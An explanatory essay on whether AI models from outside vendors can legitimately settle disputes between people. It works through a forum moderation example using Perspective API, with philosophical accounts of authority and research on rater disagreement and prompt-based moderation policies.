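# The legitimacy of using a third-party AI model to settle disputes between people

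## What does it mean for an outside AI model to settle a dispute?

Platforms, arbitration bodies and some courts now use AI models to help settle disputes between people, such as whether a comment breaks a forum's rules, which side should win a claim over an unpaid bill, or how a divorcing couple might come to terms. The model often comes from an outside company that has no part in the dispute. A "ruling" here means a model's decision on the disputed question, whether that is a label ("toxic"), a recommended outcome or a draft judgment. The legitimacy of a ruling concerns both whether anyone had the right to make it and whether the people subject to it think so.

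Suppose a member of an online forum tells a friend there that he loves him, adding a swear word for emphasis. A classifier marks the comment as toxic, a moderator with a long queue accepts the label and removes the comment, and the member objects. Each step is realistic. Discourse, whose software runs many online forums, offers a plugin that sends posts to Perspective API, a classifier made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The classifier returns a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic. The forum's administrators choose a threshold, and the plugin flags any post above it for moderators to review but does not delete posts itself. The plugin's documentation includes a similar affectionate sentence with a swear word as an example. At the default thresholds, the standard classifier flags the sentence, but an experimental "severe toxicity" classifier does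 not.

### The parties, the deployer and the vendor

The parties are the people or organisations in the dispute, here the member who swore and whoever wants the comment removed. The deployer is the platform, community or institution that applies a model to disputes, here the forum. The vendor is the company that makes the model and controls its training, updates and availability, here Jigsaw. One body can hold two of these roles. In content moderation, the deployer is often also a party, because the member's real dispute is with the forum.

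*Judicialization and the Construction of Governance* (Stone Sweet, 1999) treats two disputants and a resolver as a government in miniature, and identifies two sources of the resolver's authority. Sometimes both sides choose the resolver, as when villagers go to a sage, and their choice confers the authority. In other cases the resolver holds an office, as a judge does, and one side can bring the other in against its will. The office also depends on delegation, because a political community gave it that authority at some earlier point.

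Jigsaw fits neither description, because nobody in the dispute chose it and it holds no office. Yet it defined a "toxic" comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion, and it gathered the human ratings used to train the classifier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. A member who thinks the definition is wrong for a forum of old friends can complain to the moderators, but they did not write it. The forum has little influence over Jigsaw either. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the classifier's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

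Writers on online dispute resolution, the settling of claims through internet procedures, have called the technology the "fourth party", after the two disputants and the human neutral. *The Third Party and Beyond* argues for counting the technology's provider as a fifth, because the legal and practical relations make no sense without it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI in general, fair outcomes and an open procedure do not settle the structural question of who sets the system's objectives and who has a voice in developing the model.

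A forum owner could reasonably reply that she may moderate her own forum as she likes, and that choosing a classifier is much like choosing a spam filter. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, agree that someone who already holds a power legitimately does not need fresh permission for every use of it. But they argue that automation often brings in outside experts who make substantive policy choices without having gone through whatever process entitled the original institution to decide. That creates a new relation of power, which needs its own justification. How much power passes to the vendor depends on how much the deployer lets the model do.

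### From advice to decision

In its lightest role, the model advises. *DRAssist* (2025) presents a system in which language models help a human arbitrator or adjudicator with each step of a case, including the demands of both sides, but the human decides the resolution. The forum plugin is also advisory, at least officially.

A model can go further and propose a settlement, which the parties can refuse. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, mention Amica, an Australian service that uses AI to support negotiation in divorce cases. They also describe LLMediator, an experimental platform that rewords inflammatory messages and can intervene on its own to steer the two sides toward agreement. In another experiment they report, a model wrote statements of common ground for groups split over divisive issues, and the participants consistently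 preferred these to statements written by trained humans.

In other arrangements, the model drafts a decision for a person to finalize. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a system in which the AI drafts a proposed award and a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues it. An award is the decision that ends an arbitration, and courts will normally enforce it.

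Finally, the model may decide alone. Online platforms in the European Union file a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and the European Commission collects these in a public database. Over six months in 2026, the database recorded about 3.8 billion statements, of which about 1.6 billion (43%) concerned fully automated decisions. These decisions cover prohibited products as well as speech. The total combines decisions by the platforms' own models with decisions by outside vendors' models, so the outside models' share is unknown.

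An AI model can in effect decide a dispute even when a person formally has the final say. A moderator with four hundred flags to clear before lunch, for example, will probably confirm most of what the classifier flagged. Power also shifts when the model's output is only advice. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a risk score that judges consulted when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. The judges still decided, but Northpointe, the company that developed the score, gained an influence over detention that used to belong to the state.

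### Facts, values and hard cases

Many disputes involve both a question of fact and a contested normative judgment, meaning a judgment about what is acceptable, fair or harmful on which informed people reasonably disagree. In a dispute over a late parcel, the day it arrived is a question of fact, but deciding whether a two-day delay entitles the buyer to her money back may require a contested normative judgment. Even "toxic", which sounds measurable, involves both, because Jigsaw's definition combines a prediction that readers will leave with a judgment that the comment is unreasonable. One could check the prediction by watching what readers do, but there is no comparable way to check the judgment.

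A case is easy if it has an answer that nearly everyone would accept, and hard if it has no such answer because the facts are unclear or values conflict. Many questions about values are easy, such as whether a forum should remove child pornography, and many questions about facts are hard.

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, lists four conditions that make a moderation case hard:

- Context may be missing. An American reader may take "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may remember it as a slur from the Second World War.
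- The rule may be vague. Facebook removed a post with a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, under a ban on "support or praise" for dangerous individuals. The Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's moderation, objected that the rule gave no examples of either.
- Rules may collide. Facebook took down the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War because it showed a naked child, then restored it for its historical importance.
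- A rule may produce a bad result when a moderator follows it to the letter. The Board agreed that Facebook's standards forbade calling another user a "cowardly bot", and overturned the removal anyway because it conflicted with the company's own values and with human rights law.

Such disagreement persists even among experts. By Huang's count, the United States Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases in the twenty years to June 2024, and at least one justice dissented in 26 of them.

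Stone Sweet calls a case hard for the resolver when no outcome is acceptable to both sides. In most disputes, there is a range of outcomes that both will tolerate, and a shrewd resolver aims for it, often by giving each side a partial win. In a hard case, any decision will provoke protest or defiance, so the resolver has to rely on the quality of her justification. A toxicity label leaves little room for a partial win, since the comment usually either stays or goes.

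Meta has reported that most of its moderation cases are simple, and Huang agrees that hard ones are a small minority. Even so, one percent of 1.6 billion automated decisions would be 16 million. Huang asks for accuracy, speed and transparency in easy cases. Hard cases have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against, so for those he asks for good reasons and a role for users in the process.

### The right to decide, and the belief in it

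A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, so that the parties have reason to comply even when they disagree with the decision. Perceived legitimacy depends on whether people regard the decision-maker or its ruling as rightful and fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the study of perceived legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people living under it have faith in it. Philosophers who use the normative concept reply that a government can have everyone's obedience and still lack the right to rule.

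Each kind can exist without the other. Stone and Mittelstadt point to Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, which the public regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Those companies hid wrongdoing, which is not quite the same as lacking the right to decide. The forum can provide a closer example. Suppose the members accept the classifier's flags without complaint because they wrongly assume that their own moderators wrote the standard. Now suppose instead that the members elect a panel and publish their rules in advance, and that the panel hears both sides before removing a comment by a popular member. His friends say the decision was rigged, and most of the forum believes them, even though the panel had the right to decide.

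Stone and Mittelstadt think gaps between perceived and actual legitimacy are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, numbers look objective, and vendors keep the workings secret. Stone and Mittelstadt still see a use for perceived legitimacy, since a system that nobody accepts will not last long.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as recognition by the governed. He warns that good performance does not bring recognition. Social media companies gave the public more access and reach but still met a crisis of trust. He and Stone and Mittelstadt are mostly answering different questions. Abiri could learn a great deal from a survey showing that a forum's members were content, but Stone and Mittelstadt could not use it to determine whether Jigsaw is entitled to define "toxic" for that forum.

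### Five tests

Most of what these writers ask of a ruling fits under five tests: consent, impartiality, a fair and stable procedure, reasons the loser could accept, and a way to contest the ruling. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, separate who may hold power from how the holder uses it, and argue that good conduct cannot settle who may hold it. Consent bears on who may decide, and the other four tests are mostly about how. The tests therefore shouldn't be added up into a score, because a model that passed those four might still have no right to decide.

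Consent has to be informed and voluntary, so the parties must know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. The forum member may have clicked through terms of service, but he has probably never heard of Jigsaw. Parties to a contract can give better-informed consent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) proposes "choice of model" clauses, which name the model before any dispute exists, so neither side can later pick one that favours it. Such a clause would need to specify the exact version, because later releases under the same family name can give different rulings.

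An outside vendor starts with an advantage in impartiality. Jigsaw knows neither the member nor his critic, and its standard existed before they fell out, which is what Stone Sweet means by a neutral rule. However, a model that does not know the parties may still treat them differently. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a decision-maker must also be open to persuasion, but not so open that the more skilful advocate wins regardless of the merits.

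The same work quotes a standard legal list of what a fair hearing includes: a chance to present one's case, a decision based only on material that both sides could see and answer, and a reasoned decision that addresses their arguments. The forum member got none of this from the classifier, which scores a text without information about who is speaking to whom. The standard was also unstable. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without a changelog or version pinning, which means fixing which model version will decide. A forum can regain some control by switching to a general-purpose model and giving it a policy prompt, a set of written rules for deciding cases. Discourse's staff now recommend a tool of this type because each community can adapt it.

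The test of reasons comes from John Rawls's idea that power must be justified in terms that no reasonable citizen would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that the idea applies to detailed questions, such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to stop one who would reoffend. Reasonable people will disagree about that whatever reasons they hear. The test can therefore require a ruling to connect a rule to facts that the loser recognises as relevant, but not to persuade him. A bare score of 0.93 does not make that connection. Where explaining every decision is impractical, Abiri would accept published principles, with short plain-language letters when the stakes are high.

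Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a ruling, challenge it and have it changed. The need for it is clear from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), which reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that a human judge's legitimacy rests on a framework of accountability, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce that framework for an AI arbiter. The forum's moderators could restore the member's comment in a minute. Its administrators could raise the threshold or switch to the "severe toxicity" classifier. Either change would probably let the next comment like it through, but would apply to every post on the forum. Only Jigsaw could retrain the classifiers, and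 the member has no standing with Jigsaw.

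## If a model judges better than people do, does that give it authority?

A forum member who has no standing with the vendor might still have good reason to accept the model's ruling if the model judges comments better than anyone else available. Moderators get tired, have friends among the members and may spend only seconds on each flag. A model that was more accurate, faster and less biased would remove fewer harmless comments and miss fewer vicious ones. Rejecting its rulings on principle would mean treating some people worse than necessary.

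Much of the evidence that models judge better is older than the models now in use. In one comparison Huang cites, ChatGPT usually labelled content more accurately than paid crowd workers. In another, by OpenAI, language models did about as well as lightly trained moderators and worse than experts. Human moderators took ten to thirty seconds over a post, and language models took a few. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a fair test of the argument for their authority should assume that they beat the experts too.

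### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an account of authority that fits this argument closely. He called it the service conception, because an authority earns its position by serving the people who follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) breaks the account into three claims, which are easier to follow with two people, Ann and Ben:

- **Normal justification.** The normal way to show that Ann has authority over Ben is to show that he is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he accepts her directives as binding than if he tries to follow those reasons directly.
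- **Dependence.** Ann should base her directives on reasons that already apply to Ben and bear on what he is to do.
- **Pre-emption.** Ann's directive replaces those reasons in Ben's thinking. He does not weigh it against them.

Citizens, for example, already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good. A government that sets a fair and efficient tax helps them do so by telling them how much to pay.

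On the forum, the member and his critic both have reason to let friends talk freely and to keep other readers from leaving in disgust. But each is a poor judge of how to balance these reasons, since one wrote the comment and the other wants it removed. Raz thought that people who know their judgment may be biased can do better by following someone else. This was his answer to the anarchist Robert Paul Wolff, who held that a rational person must always act on his own moral assessment. If the model balances the reasons better than the parties can, they should accept its ruling, whoever built it.

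Authority of this sort covers only the people who would do better by following the model, and only the matters on which they would. A model could have authority over a new moderator but not a veteran, or over spam but not jokes. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than getting the best result. Government psychologists might pick better friends for a man than he would, but he should still choose them himself. The way old friends talk to each other on their own forum may fall under the same exception.

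*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's account to AI and distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives reasons to act. A toxicity score of 0.93 is at most a reason to believe that readers will find the comment toxic. The forum turns the score into a directive by removing comments based on it. For the affectionate swear word, that directive fails Raz's test. The classifier has no information about the two friends, so the forum would do better to ask them than to follow the label.

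The classifier might still judge better than the moderators over a year of posts, in which case they need a policy for exceptions. Raz advised departing from rules only in clear cases, so that people don't have to rethink every case. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that his account does not support excluding contrary reasons. If the aim is good outcomes, a habit of automatic obedience that people can override will probably do better. The argument concerns the state, but such a habit is also sensible for moderators. A moderator can approve flags by habit and stop at one that looks like banter, provided she has time to read the posts.

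Someone who gives excellent guidance may still have no right to be obeyed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client will make more money by following her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but he does not answer to her for it and she cannot demand that he comply. Raz replied that his condition concerns only whether Ben has a duty to follow Ann, which is a separate question from whether Ann has a right to rule him. This reply concedes a lot for disputes, because the member wants to know whether the forum may take down his comment against his will, not whether he would be wise to agree. *The Role of Authority* makes the related point that being able to play an authority's role is not enough to have authority.

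The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a more extreme example from Thomas Christiano. George opposes the Nazis but runs a chemical weapons factory for them, because he will run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. He acts on his own reasons best by following their orders, yet it seems perverse to say that they have authority over him. Nathan Adams would repair Raz's account by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. A toxicity classifier cannot recognise a responsibility, so the vendor or the forum would have to do so on its behalf. Jigsaw retrained its classifier without a changelog, which gives little reason to think that it recognised this responsibility.

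Raz's condition may also leave out a reason to comply that does not depend on better judgment. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the condition does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. On one common view of democracy, people who lose a vote should go along with the result, even if the majority chose badly, because refusing would treat their fellow citizens as less than equals. Members who lost a vote on swearing would have this reason to comply. Nobody voted for the classifier, so its defenders have to rely on its accuracy.

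### Why being right does not make someone boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. A doctor, for example, knows more than her patient, but her right to operate on him comes mainly from his consent.

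Estlund uses "authority" for the moral power to create a duty by giving a command, and "legitimacy" for the moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. He holds that commands are legitimate only if their justification is acceptable to every qualified point of view. He leaves open exactly which views qualify, but he excludes the view that one race has a right to rule others. A view can qualify without being true, so even if the Pope has direct access to God's will, Estlund argues, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on grounds drawn from Catholic doctrine.

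A very accurate model is in much the same position as the Pope. Suppose a member objects that no outside model understands how these friends talk. He may be mistaken, but his view is neither crazy nor vicious, so the forum cannot justify the ruling to him just by insisting that the model judges better than people do. If another member objects to losing a racist post because he thinks its targets are inferior, his objection does not count against the ruling. Estlund's test would treat the two objections differently even if the model were equally confident about both comments.

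Impartiality would not be enough to give the model authority either. Estlund points out that a coin toss is fair, yet nobody would accept it as a way of making laws. He prefers the comparison with a jury trial. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not release a convict whom he privately believes innocent. It binds them partly because evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation tend to produce correct verdicts, and people with very different outlooks can accept that they do. A model might match a jury's accuracy without any of these procedures. The parties would then need some other reason to trust it, such as a track record that both could check. Checking its record is feasible for disputes about delivery dates but much harder for disputes about whether something was offensive.

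Estlund argues that a person can come under an authority without actually consenting to it, if it would be wrong for him to refuse. His example is someone whose friend has helped him a lot, and who ought to agree to take directions while cleaning the friend's garage. Members of a forum swamped with spam might be wrong to refuse all automatic filtering. It is harder to see why they would be wrong to refuse one company's definition of toxicity when the forum could write its own.

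Estlund confines the question of legitimacy to violence and imprisonment, including threats of them, so his test was not made for a forum removing a comment. An arbitration award that a court will enforce comes much closer to what he has in mind. Reasonable people also disagree about which views are reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of this family of theories argue that a definition of "reasonable" strict enough to produce agreement is itself controversial, while a looser one leaves people disagreeing about basic principles. For example, a forum that counted only people who dislike swearing as reasonable would already have decided a dispute about swearing.

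### What accuracy means when people disagree

Huang argues that "more accurate" has no clear meaning in hard cases, although the case for deference assumes that it does. In August 2024, he found 1,220 Google Scholar results on language models and content moderation, 844 of which mentioned accuracy. Studies usually measure accuracy by treating human decisions as the correct answers. Facebook similarly checked its own moderators' decisions against those of a separate panel of three reviewers. This method works when people agree on the labels, but when they disagree, a high score shows only that the model agrees with whoever chose the labels.

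A question may have a right answer even when people disagree about it, and Estlund, for one, thinks that disputed questions can have better and worse answers. But researchers cannot test a model against a right answer that nobody can identify. So no benchmark can show that the model meets Raz's condition, which requires that the member and his critic would act better by following it.

Huang next distinguishes accuracy in single cases from the accuracy of the whole system. Moderators make two kinds of error, removing harmless posts and leaving harmful ones up, and reducing one usually increases the other. Someone has to choose which error to tolerate, and on the forum the administrators do so when they set the threshold. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Huang imagines a system that is right 99.99% of the time but makes most of its mistakes about LGBTQ users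 or racial minorities. At that error rate, the 1.6 billion automated decisions in the European database would still include 160,000 mistakes.

Perfect accuracy would also require a single standard of correctness for everyone. Users of a global platform reasonably disagree about nudity, insults and much else, so a uniform standard would impose one set of values on them all and leave little room to contest it. Huang counts consistency and predictability as part of a system's accuracy, but he objects to treating open disagreement as an error to eliminate.

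Huang concludes from this that moderation is a form of government, carried out by companies that no constitution or election has authorized. He thinks accuracy, speed and transparency are enough only in easy cases. In hard cases, he thinks the loser needs notice, a chance to comment, a right of appeal, and an explanation that addresses the facts, the rules and the loser's own concerns.

Huang therefore gives language models a supporting role. Conventional classifiers would handle categories with little controversy. In categories such as hate speech, a language model would pick out the hard cases for human moderators, give the moderators context and help draft explanations. Experts would take the most important cases and those where the user was still unsatisfied.

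The sorting is the weakest part of this plan, because it determines which users get a careful hearing. Huang suggests detecting hard cases by the model's confidence or its disagreement with a human moderator. But he also cites research that finds language models tend to be overconfident and their uncertainty does not closely match disagreement among people. A model that confidently labeled the affectionate swear word toxic would treat the case as easy.

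His reasons for reserving hard cases for human experts are also questionable. He says that experts are more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with his view that hard cases have no agreed answer. He also says that experts justify their decisions better, but that may not hold for newer models. A stronger reason, suggested by his account of moderation as government, is that users can hold a named panel responsible for its decisions.

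### What those who govern owe

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, adapts Estlund's worry about rule by experts to rule by algorithms. He argues that, privacy concerns aside, algorithms seriously threaten the legitimacy of public decisions. He thinks that neither resisting nor accommodating them is likely to succeed without risking other things people value in collective decision-making. He fears that people will have less and less room to take part in decisions. Greater accuracy would not remove this worry and could make it worse, since people have less reason to stay involved with a system that is usually right. Danaher is writing about legislatures, courts and bureaucracies, so his argument applies more directly to a court that adopts a vendor's model than to a hobby forum.

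*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) applies its argument to online speech. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, and social media companies do this when they police what users say. He argues that even power used for good ends is in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-determination, so good results alone cannot justify it. Software also concentrates power. The head of Northpointe could affect bail decisions in dozens of American jurisdictions by telling COMPAS's engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, that kind of reach required legislatures and courts. A vendor that changes its toxicity classifier can likewise affect every forum that uses it.

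Lazar's remedy is a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power govern them legitimately and with proper authority. Secrecy, complexity and the obscurity of machine learning make this difficult. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page document on risks, but disclosed neither its training data nor its size. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports that Lazar wants explanations to cover the decision rules, the suitability of the training data as evidence, the robustness of the process, and whether the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. Jigsaw published its definition of toxicity, which helps explain the decision rules. But without records of who the raters were, the forum's members cannot judge whether the ratings are good evidence of what is toxic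 in their forum.

Lazar's explanations are for the whole community, while Huang's are mainly for the person who lost. Lazar thinks an individual right to explanation complements his own view, so a forum could owe both. They disagree more sharply about explanations that a model writes for a decision it didn't make. Huang sees promise in them, partly because studies found that readers thought them convincing. Lazar thinks feeling that you understand is not enough, and gives the example of QAnon followers, who no doubt think they understand American politics. A fluent paragraph written to defend a toxicity score could satisfy the member without telling him why the classifier flagged his comment.

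Critics can reply that a decision-maker might have the right to decide even if ordinary people cannot find that out. There is a similar dispute over Raz, who held that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about an authority's legitimacy before they are justified in following it. Placani criticises his account on that basis in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Whatever the answer for governments, the loser of a dispute has to decide whether to comply, and a right he cannot detect does not help him make that decision.

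### Which disputes could a model decide?

Filtering spam is the easiest case. A good filter helps nearly everyone act on reasons they already have, and few qualified points of view would object to it. Huang would be satisfied if the filter were accurate, fast and open to public scrutiny. Lazar would still want members to be able to check what it removes and why, in case "spam" came to include criticism of the forum's owner. Danaher's worry matters little here, because hardly anyone wants to take part in sorting spam.

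A model could also decide what day a parcel arrived, if both sides can inspect the carrier's records. Whether a two-day delay earns a refund is less straightforward. Raz thought political authorities get much of their legitimacy from securing coordination, and a buyer and seller may likewise need a settled answer more than an ideal one. Estlund's test points toward choosing a refund rule that both could accept, publishing it before the sale, and having the model only apply it. His test applies more strongly if a court would enforce the result.

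These accounts give different answers about the affectionate swear word. Raz's condition would let a model decide if it had enough context to do better than the members, unless this is something friends should settle for themselves. Under Estlund's, the answer would depend on whether people with different views on swearing could accept how the forum chose its standard. Huang would leave the decision to a person and use the model to find context. Danaher's argument would count against a final ruling by the model, however accurate, if the members had no part in the decision. Lazar's could allow the model to rule, but only if the forum could tell its members whose definition and whose ratings the label was based on.

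## When a model calls a comment toxic, whose standard is it applying?

A forum would have to name several groups to tell its members whose definition and ratings produced a toxicity label. With a trained classifier such as Perspective API, the vendor defines toxicity, paid raters apply that definition to example comments, and the forum decides how high a score must be before it removes a comment. With a policy prompt, the forum writes the rules, but the vendor's training still affects how the model applies them.

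### From raters' opinions to a score

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and published code to work out how Jigsaw built Perspective. Jigsaw collected comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and paid crowd workers to rate each one on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The instructions contained a definition and eight examples, and Jigsaw first tested the workers on comments with "correct" answers. Jigsaw therefore chose the definition, the examples and the standard for a reliable rater. It also chose to show each comment without the conversation around it, so raters who saw the forum member's comment could not have known that he was talking to an old friend.

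Jigsaw then turned each comment's ratings into a single label. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a set of developer notes on Perspective, three to ten raters tagged each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic, so six out of ten gave a label of 0.6. Counting every rater equally is also a value choice, because it gives someone who has been the target of a slur no more say than someone who has never heard it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports Jigsaw's view that weighting raters by expertise or background could make a model more accurate, but Jigsaw left this to future work.

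The classifier learns to predict these labels from the text of the comments. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version trained on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed toward English. Nobody rates a new comment on the forum, so the classifier extrapolates from its training data. Its score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is, so a mild insult that almost everyone recognises as rude can score higher than a cruel remark that only some readers understand.

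Engineers also adjust the training data when the results look wrong. After Perspective's launch in 2017, users found that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "black". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training set, where most comments containing identity terms were labelled toxic. Rieder and Skop explain that Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them as examples of non-toxic text. This worked well for the listed terms, but Jigsaw had decided which groups' names to include.

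Sometimes the standard comes from another institution. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments, and Jigsaw used the moderators' tags to train a separate set of classifiers. One of them, "likely to reject", predicts whether the Times would have rejected a comment, and other news outlets have used it on their own readers' comments. A former Times editor told Rieder and Skop that the moderators had begun tagging comments a decade earlier, and would probably have used finer categories if they had known how the tags would be used.

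The deployer takes part only at the last step, when it picks a threshold. Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes how this works in Coral's commenting software for news sites. Coral set the default threshold at 0.8, so a site that never changes it is using Coral's choice. A reader whose comment scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to reword it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a moderator.

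Thresholds also depend on staffing. The notes from ModsysML suggest that a site with few moderators might hold only comments scoring 0.9 or more, while a publisher with a large team could review everything and spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7. The same comment could therefore be published unread on one site and reviewed carefully on another, even if both sites disapprove of the same things.

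### The same comment with different raters

Suppose ten raters read the member's affectionate comment and six call it toxic. The label is 0.6, and a well-trained classifier should give similar comments a score of about 0.6. The forum would take the comment down if it removes everything above 0.5, but leave it up if the threshold is 0.8.

Suppose Jigsaw had recruited the ten raters from the forum, where friends routinely swear at each other, and only two had objected. Or suppose the raters had come from a community where people rarely swear, and nine had objected.

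| Raters | Call it toxic | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General crowd workers | 6 of 10 | about 0.6 | comes down | stays up |
| Members of the forum | 2 of 10 | about 0.2 | stays up | stays up |
| People who rarely swear | 9 of 10 | about 0.9 | comes down | comes down |

Averaging can also hide the view of a smaller group. Suppose 80% of raters come from a group in which 70% find a comment toxic, and the other 20% come from a group in which nobody does. The average is 0.56, so a forum with a threshold of 0.5 removes the comment even though nobody in the smaller group objects to it. The forum could keep the comment by raising its threshold to 0.6, but it would then also keep every other comment scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, including some that the smaller group finds vile. Changing the threshold changes how many comments the forum removes but not how comments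 rank, because the ranking comes from ratings the forum cannot change.

These numbers are invented, but real raters differ in this way. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

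Beliefs mattered less in ratings of swearing. People with more traditional values were more offended by posts such as a complaint that mosquito bites "fucking hurt", but the correlation was only 0.25. Including more traditionalists among the raters would probably raise the score of the member's comment, though the choice of raters could affect a racist post's score more.

Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled, using 571 posts and 173 raters. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated better with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). They called this comparison a pilot study, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Jigsaw has since replaced the model. The study is much better evidence that people's ratings vary with their beliefs than that Perspective favoured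 any one group.

Later studies support this. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. Even when they all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that the ratio of toxic to non-toxic judgments could vary greatly with raters' gender, age and politics, and that seeing the surrounding conversation also affected their judgments. Jigsaw's own list of publications includes research showing that raters' identity has a statistically significant effect on how they label comments about identity.

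The standard can also vary by language. For languages with little forum data, Jigsaw machine-translated labelled English comments, so judgments about English text became the standard for speakers of those languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages. On average, a platform would moderate four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Whatever the cause, a platform that set the same threshold for both languages would hold German speakers to a stricter rule.

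One remedy is to recruit raters from the community that a comment concerns. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted and uses among its own members with affection or pride. Twenty-one people from the targeted communities rated 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) or the b-word. The raters barely agreed, scoring 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

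The raters came through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI research. If people with that much in common disagree, a wider sample would be unlikely to agree on one standard. Even so, the classifier, Perspective, matched the communities' judgments poorly. For the n-word and the f-word, it came closer to what the raters would report if the author were an outsider.

### Letting the deployer write the rules

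With Perspective about to close, platforms are turning to tools that take a policy prompt. A moderator writes the rules in ordinary language, and the software sends them with the comment to a language model. The model returns a label and often a reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way.

The forum could write a rule such as "Swearing between friends is fine; remove insults that are meant to hurt" and change it the same afternoon if it worked badly. The forum would need no raters, no averaging and usually no threshold. But the model, instead of the raters, would have to determine whether a particular comment is friendly.

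Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that dropping the raters removes a protection against misread rules. In a large set of labelled examples, thousands of correct labels outweigh an occasional misreading. With a prompt, the wording alone has to convey what the rules mean.

Researchers tested how much the wording of a policy matters on 2,115 playlist requests that users of a music platform had typed and moderators had already labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same rules and had it sort the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm or no violation. A version with altered punctuation reached 78.9% accuracy and a more concise one reached 79.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the two versions produced different rulings on some of the same requests. A user could therefore have a request ruled a violation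 because of how someone punctuated the policy, and it is hard to describe that as applying anybody's standard.

Palla and colleagues note that when a ruling looks wrong, it is difficult to tell whether the fault lies in the prompt's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or the combination of the two. The person who lost the dispute needs to know, because the moderators can fix the wording but only the vendor can retrain the model. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every change to the prompt, with the reason for it and the rulings before and after. Such a log would show when a change in wording coincided with a change in rulings, even if nobody could explain why.

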